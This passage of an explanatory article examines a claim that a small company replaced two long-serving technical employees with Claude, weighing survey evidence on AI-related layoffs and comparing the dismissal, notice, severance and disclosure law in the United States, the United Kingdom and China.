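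According to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, Gallup asked both groups how often they used AI and estimated how this and other factors were associated with losing a job. The link between AI use and job loss remained after allowing for age, education and industry. But the technology figures are based on few people. James and Pendell report that 13% of the laid-off workers came from the technology industry, which would be about 86 of the 660.

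The survey also counted people who were still unemployed. Those who had lost a job and quickly found another were in the employed group, so the result depends on how long people take to find work as well as on how often they lose it. Roughly:

share unemployed after a layoff = layoffs per worker per year × average years out of work

If both groups lost their jobs at the same rate of 12% a year, but frequent AI users took six months to find work and the others took eighteen, the survey results would be 6% and 18%, even though AI use had no effect on who was laid off. A threefold difference in search time is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. Gallup did adjust for how long ago each layoff happened, but that adjustment can't account for people who had already found new jobs.

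People who use AI also differ from those who don't in other ways. They may work for growing companies that can afford new tools, or do the kind of work that employers want to keep. James and Pendell mention skills and type of role as possible explanations. For example, someone who spends the day replacing broken laptops has little use for Claude, and their company may dismiss them because it has switched to rented equipment.

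A 6% probability, or about one person in 17, would not have made the October workers safe. They may well have used Claude every day. If the company wanted to eliminate their positions, their skill with it might even have helped convince the owner that Claude could do the work.

### Long-serving staff at a small company

The studies mostly find that AI reduces hiring of juniors, whereas the poster describes a company dismissing experienced staff. That is a reason to think such dismissals are uncommon, but a small company has fewer ways to cut staff costs than most of the employers in these studies.

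A company with 100 developers, 10 of whom leave each year, can shrink its team by a tenth in a year without dismissing anyone. A company with two technical employees who leave at the same rate loses one about every five years, and it probably has no junior position to leave unfilled. If its owner decides that Claude can do most of the technical work, the only way to save a salary soon is to dismiss a long-serving employee. That one departure can remove an entire function, which almost never happens at a large company.

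The best data barely cover companies like this one. Few firms in the ADP sample have fewer than 10 employees. The sample also includes only firms with records for the whole period, so it leaves out any that opened or closed during it. Household surveys include people who work for tiny companies, but too few in any one technical job to show a trend. If small firms were replacing experienced staff more often than large ones, these studies would probably miss it.

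However, Lichtenberg reports that growth in AI use has slowed among businesses with fewer than 10 employees, so the smallest firms are not obviously leading the change. A very small business may have nobody with time to find out what an agent can do, although a company that employed a lead developer and an IT worker would have been better placed than most to find out.

Timing could matter more than size. The Stanford data end in June 2026, four months before the post, and the models have improved a great deal since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, also reports the bank's finding that companies have historically saved layoffs due to automation for downturns. If Goldman is right, a lack of layoffs in an ordinary year doesn't show that AI can't replace the workers. A small company can have a bad year even when the rest of the economy is doing fine,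 for example if it loses its largest customer.

Most employers were still keeping their staff in late 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, describes a "low-hire, low-fire" job market that Goldman expects to last another year. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research from California by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. If studies elsewhere find the same, the October post will look less unusual.

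Low hiring also makes it a bad time to lose a long-held job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman found workers aged 35 and over suffered most after AI-related layoffs, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. Experienced workers therefore seem less likely than juniors to miss out on work because of AI, but those who lose a job may suffer more.

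Gallup's survey allows a very rough estimate of how many people are in the poster's position. When Gallup asked laid-off workers to describe the main reason in their own words, only 1% named AI or automation. The figure in O'Bannon's article is far higher, at 53%, largely because respondents to that survey were asked whether AI had played any part. One per cent of the 1.9 million monthly layoffs and discharges is 19,000 people. If technology workers make up 13% of them, as they do of laid-off workers generally, about 2,500 technology workers a month lose their jobs mainly to AI or automation.

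The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because 1% of 660 respondents is only about seven people, and workers don't always know why they lost their jobs. Most of the 2,500 wouldn't be long-serving staff at a company with two technical employees. But even if only one in a hundred were, that would be about 25 people a month in the United States alone, and it would not be surprising if one of them wrote about it on Reddit.

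## What the law requires when an employer replaces staff with AI

The legal requirements depend heavily on the country, and the post's country is unknown. Suppose a company dismisses two long-serving employees and gives their work to Claude. In most of the United States, it needs no reason. In Britain, it would have to consult both workers and pay them, and in China, it may have broken the law. The table shows the legal minimum in each country for a 50-year-old with 18 years of service.

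| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the employer need a reason? | No, in almost every state | Yes, and redundancy is one | Yes, from a list in the statute |
| Minimum notice | None | 12 weeks | 30 days, or a month's pay instead |
| Minimum pay for losing the job | None | Up to £16,897.50 | 18 months' wages, or 36 if the dismissal was unlawful, with a cap for high earners |

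### United States

American employment is usually "at will", which means either side can end it at any time, for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause after a probationary period. A union agreement or an individual contract can also require a reason, but few IT workers at small companies have either. No law forbids replacing someone with software. Federal law doesn't require severance pay either, so a worker with 18 years of service gets whatever the company has promised or chooses to offer.

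The main federal law on layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, which requires 60 days' written notice. It applies to employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-time staff. A closure requires notice only if at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. Without a closure, the layoff must include at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or at least 500 people. Two dismissals would not require notice under the act, whatever the company's size.

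Some states have lower thresholds, but they are still too high to cover the layoffs in the Reddit claim. In New York, a layoff of 25 full-time employees can require 90 days' notice if they are at least a third of the staff at the site, according to Gutstein and Uddin's *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). California's law covers employers with 75 or more staff and layoffs of 50 or more, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

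Age discrimination law is more likely to matter to the two workers. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over at employers with 20 or more employees. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an employer doesn't break this law merely by acting on an employee's years of service, even though older workers tend to have more of them. An owner who dismisses the lead developer because 18 years of pay rises have made the job expensive is therefore probably safe. An owner who says that people over 50 will never learn to work with AI, or who keeps a 28-year-old in the same job without a good explanation, is at legal risk.

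The worker must also show that the employer would have kept them if not for their age, as the Supreme Court held in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009). The age claim fails if the company would also have replaced a 30-year-old with Claude. The same counterfactual test applies to whether AI caused a layoff.

Companies commonly offer severance pay in return for a promise not to sue, and age law also restricts these agreements. Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, a worker aged 40 or over can give up age claims only in a clearly written agreement that mentions those claims, advises the worker in writing to see a lawyer, and offers something the worker wasn't already owed. The worker gets 21 days to consider the agreement if dismissed alone, or 45 days if dismissed in a group programme, and can back out within seven days of signing.

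Under the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, a programme exists when an employer offers two or more employees extra pay for a waiver. The October layoffs may have been just large enough to qualify. But the regulations are meant for a standard package, so two individually negotiated deals might not count.

In a group programme the employer must also disclose which part of the company it considered for the layoffs and how it decided who was eligible. It must list the job titles and ages of the people it selected, and the ages of those in the same job or unit whom it kept. If the two workers were the whole department, they would learn almost nothing from the list. If other technical staff stayed on, the two could see whether the company had kept the younger ones. Mistakes can be expensive for the employer, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Oubre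 v. Entergy Operations* (1998) that a worker who signed a defective waiver could sue over age discrimination without first returning the severance pay.

Workers under 40 have no such federal protection. WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026) describes a pending New York bill that would give workers set periods to consider and revoke any severance agreement that releases claims. New York's new rules on access to personnel records, in force since November 8, could also help a worker there learn what reason the company recorded for the dismissal.

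### Reporting AI layoffs in the United States

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI in layoff notices. Employers can tick a box to report that "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and those that tick it must name the technology. No employer ticked it in roughly the first year. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counts more than 750 notices in that time, affecting nearly 28,300 employees.

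The form may explain part of this. Gutstein and Uddin call the question mandatory, but National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) says the state never amended the statute to include it, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether their use of AI counts as automation, or whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs or just one of several. Employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb expects that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance (quoted in Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026).

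So a count of zero is weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs. Most of those 28,300 people probably lost their jobs for other reasons, since employers cited bankruptcy, lost contracts and relocation. But it would be surprising if AI had played no part in any of the layoffs in the 750 notices.

California put its version into statute with SB 951, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer's notice will have to include the job functions it is automating, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). AI needn't be the only cause, which was one of the points New York left open. The state will publish quarterly totals. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties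 are unchanged, so a two-person layoff still goes unreported. Connecticut's new law, in force since October, also ties its AI disclosure to WARN notices.

A second New York measure, the AI Labor Information Act, would base its reporting requirement on the size of the company instead of the size of the layoff. It passed the legislature in June, and National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) says that Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), every business in the state with more than 50 people, and every publicly traded one, would report once a year. It would estimate how many employees it had displaced "due in full or in part" to AI, how many it had hired because of AI, and how many vacancies it had decided not to fill. A company that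 didn't report could be fined up to $500 a day, but it would have 90 days to correct the failure.

The New York bill is the only one of these state measures that could record dismissals like those in the Reddit post. If Hochul signed it, and the company were in New York and had 51 employees, the company's first report would be due on March 1, 2027 and would cover 2026. The two dismissals would be counted in a published total, but the workers would get no notice or money under the bill. The bill would also cover positions that companies leave empty, which matters because most of AI's measurable effect on jobs so far has been on hiring.

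Critics doubt that the numbers would mean much. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that the bill doesn't distinguish between the two. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warns that lawmakers could draw faulty conclusions from the totals, and would rather the state got data from AI developers. Anthropic's data would also be incomplete, because it can see how much a company uses Claude but not whom the company has dismissed.

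Congress has passed nothing comparable. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job effects every quarter, according to Warner's office (2025). House members introduced their own version in June 2026. Warner has also proposed a Workforce Transparency Act, which American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* describes as voluntary.

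The federal government could also limit what the states do. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) describes a discussion draft from June that would affect how employers manage layoffs and override state AI laws. It is unclear whether a state rule about layoff notices would count as an AI law.

### United Kingdom

In Britain, the legal question is whether the two workers were redundant. Under section 139 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a dismissal is for redundancy if the main reason is that the business needs fewer employees "to carry out work of a particular kind", or expects to. Closing the business or the workplace also counts.

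The test is whether the business needs fewer employees to do the work, even if the work still has to be done. The company's order form still has to be maintained, but if Claude maintains it, the company needs fewer employees for that work. The section adds that the need can fall "for whatever reason", so it is hard to argue that software is an exception. An expected fall is enough, so an owner who dismisses both workers before knowing whether Claude can replace them can still be making them redundant, even if it turns out that Claude can't.

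In *Murray v Foyle Meats* (1999), the House of Lords, then the highest court, reduced all this to two questions of fact: whether the need for employees has fallen, and whether that is why the employer dismissed this person. A tribunal therefore doesn't have to decide whether AI caused the fall, which is often hard to prove. If the company had hired an outside IT support firm to do the work instead, separate rules on business transfers might have moved the IT worker's job to that firm.

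Redundancy is a potentially fair reason for dismissal, but the employer must also carry out the dismissal fairly. It must consult employee representatives only if it proposes at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days. For smaller numbers, the leading case is *Polkey v AE Dayton Services* (1987), which holds that an employer normally acts unreasonably unless it warns and consults the people affected, selects them on a fair basis, and takes reasonable steps to find them other work in the company.

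An employer has to consult workers while they can still influence the decision, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Haycocks v ADP RPO UK* (2024). The lead developer might propose staying on two days a week to direct Claude and check its changes, which could well be a better plan than the owner's. The owner has to consider the proposal but can refuse it. If the company bought the subscription, transferred the passwords and only then called the two workers into a meeting, a tribunal would probably find the dismissals unfair.

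Fair selection matters mainly if other technical staff stayed on. In that case, the employer has to consider who does similar work, put those people in one pool, and choose between them using criteria it can justify, such as skills or disciplinary record. If the two were the whole department and the employer cut both positions, it did not have to select between employees.

Tribunals don't normally ask whether the redundancies were a good business decision, so evidence that Claude was bad at the job would not win the case by itself. Even if the employee wins, the tribunal can cut the compensation for lost earnings, sometimes to a few weeks' pay, if a fair process would have ended in dismissal anyway.

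Both workers would be entitled to statutory redundancy pay even if the company did everything properly. An employee with at least two years of service gets half a week's pay for each full year worked under the age of 22, one week's pay for each year from 22 to 40, and one and a half weeks' pay for each year from 41. The law counts no more than 20 years, and since April 2026 it has limited a week's pay to £751 in Great Britain. A 50-year-old with 18 years of service has nine years in the top band and nine in the middle one:

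9 × 1.5 + 9 × 1 = 22.5 weeks

22.5 × £751 = £16,897.50

The limit greatly reduces the redundancy payment for a well-paid developer. For someone earning £60,000 a year, £16,897.50 is less than 15 weeks' actual pay. Twelve weeks' notice on full pay adds about £13,800. The company would owe two such workers a little over £61,000, which is about half their combined annual salary and far more than a year of Claude on any flat plan. These payments raise the initial cost of replacing the workers but don't change the long-run saving much.

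### China

An employer in China can dismiss an employee only on a ground listed in the Labour Contract Law. Companies that replace staff with AI have relied on Article 40, which allows dismissal when a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Two rulings published since late 2025 reject this argument.

Beijing's human resources and social security bureau published the first in December 2025, in a set of model labour arbitration cases. A worker surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since 2009. In 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI, abolished Liu's department and dismissed him. The arbitrators held that a major change has to be something the company couldn't have foreseen or controlled, such as a natural disaster or a relocation forced by a policy change.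 Adopting AI was the company's own choice in response to competition, and dismissing Liu passed the risk of that choice on to him.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the second case in April 2026. A worker surnamed Zhou checked the quality of an AI model's answers for 25,000 yuan a month. The company decided that AI could do this work and offered him another position at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, it dismissed him. The court agreed that adopting AI was not a major change in the legal sense, and also found that a job paying 40% less was not a reasonable alternative. Chinese press reports put Zhou's compensation at about 260,000 yuan.

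Both dismissals were unlawful. The standard compensation for an unlawful dismissal is twice the ordinary severance of one month's wages for each year of service, so someone with 18 years would get 36 months' wages instead of 18. For people who earn more than three times the local average, the law caps the monthly wage used in the calculation and counts at most 12 years of service, so a senior developer might get much less. A worker can ask for the job back instead of compensation.

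The Chinese rulings reject one legal ground for dismissal, so news reports that China has banned AI layoffs overstate them. Model cases guide later decisions but do not strictly bind them. A company can still agree with the worker on a departure, or retrain the worker and offer a comparable position.

The company may also be able to use Article 41, on larger layoffs, which lists "major technological innovation" as a ground. This article applies when a company dismisses at least 20 people or at least 10% of its staff. The two October layoffs would meet this threshold only if the company had 20 or fewer employees. It would first have to try changing the workers' contracts, explain the situation to the union or all the staff 30 days ahead, and report its plan to the labour authorities. It is uncertain whether buying a subscription would count as major technological innovation.

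Under Article 42, a company can't use either ground to dismiss someone who has worked there for 15 years and is less than five years from retirement age.

### Whether replacement by AI needs its own law

One argument for special protection is that the employer chooses to automate and keeps the savings, while the worker bears most of the loss. The Beijing arbitrators reasoned similarly. Another is that AI may reduce demand for a whole occupation. A developer dismissed because the company lost a customer can look for the same job elsewhere, but a developer replaced by Claude may find that other employers are also using Claude instead of hiring. In that case, retraining helps more than severance pay. Michelle Hinchey, the sponsor of New York's reporting bill, warns in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) that AI could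 eliminate "the first two-thirds of our career pipeline".

Some proposals would require much more than reporting. A New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would apply to employers with at least 50 full-time staff. It would give workers displaced by AI 90 days of continued employment or equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining programme, and the employer would have to name the AI supplier. The bill covers lost positions and reduced hours, and sets a threshold of 25% of the total hours worked by all staff, but it is unclear whether the threshold applies to both. Two lost positions could be enough to trigger the requirements if the threshold applies only to reduced hours, but not if it applies to both, since two people are at most 4% of a staff of 50 or more.

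One argument for relying on ordinary redundancy law is that it treats workers equally. Someone dismissed because of AI has the same rent to pay as someone dismissed because sales fell, and it is hard to see why the first should get 90 days' wages and the second nothing. Oliver Roberts, who helped Hinchey revise the reporting bill, also argues that the law shouldn't penalise companies for adopting technology that makes them more productive. The original bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI, but Hinchey dropped the tax because nobody could say clearly enough where the money should go.

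If dismissing someone because of AI costs more than dismissing them for any other reason, employers will give another reason. Employers in New York avoided the automation box when ticking it cost them nothing directly, and they would have a much stronger motive to avoid it if it triggered 90 days' pay. British redundancy law mostly avoids this problem because the worker gets the same payment whether the owner cites Claude or a lost customer as the reason.

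A general right to notice and severance would probably help the two workers in the post more than a right that depended on proving AI's role. A general right would do little about long-term decline in an occupation, but the employment data don't yet show such a decline among experienced developers. Counting AI layoffs, however, does require asking employers whether AI was involved. According to a California Assembly analysis, existing state law did not require employers to disclose when AI was behind a layoff.

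California's legislature considered both approaches. In April, the California Senate Labor Committee's *SB 951* (2026) described a draft that would have required employers to give 90 days' notice and barred them from discharging affected workers during that time. The draft would have applied when AI displaced 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less, so two dismissals might have been enough at a company with eight employees. Larger employers would also have had to give displaced workers the first chance at other positions. By September, the legislature had removed these protections but kept the disclosure requirement.
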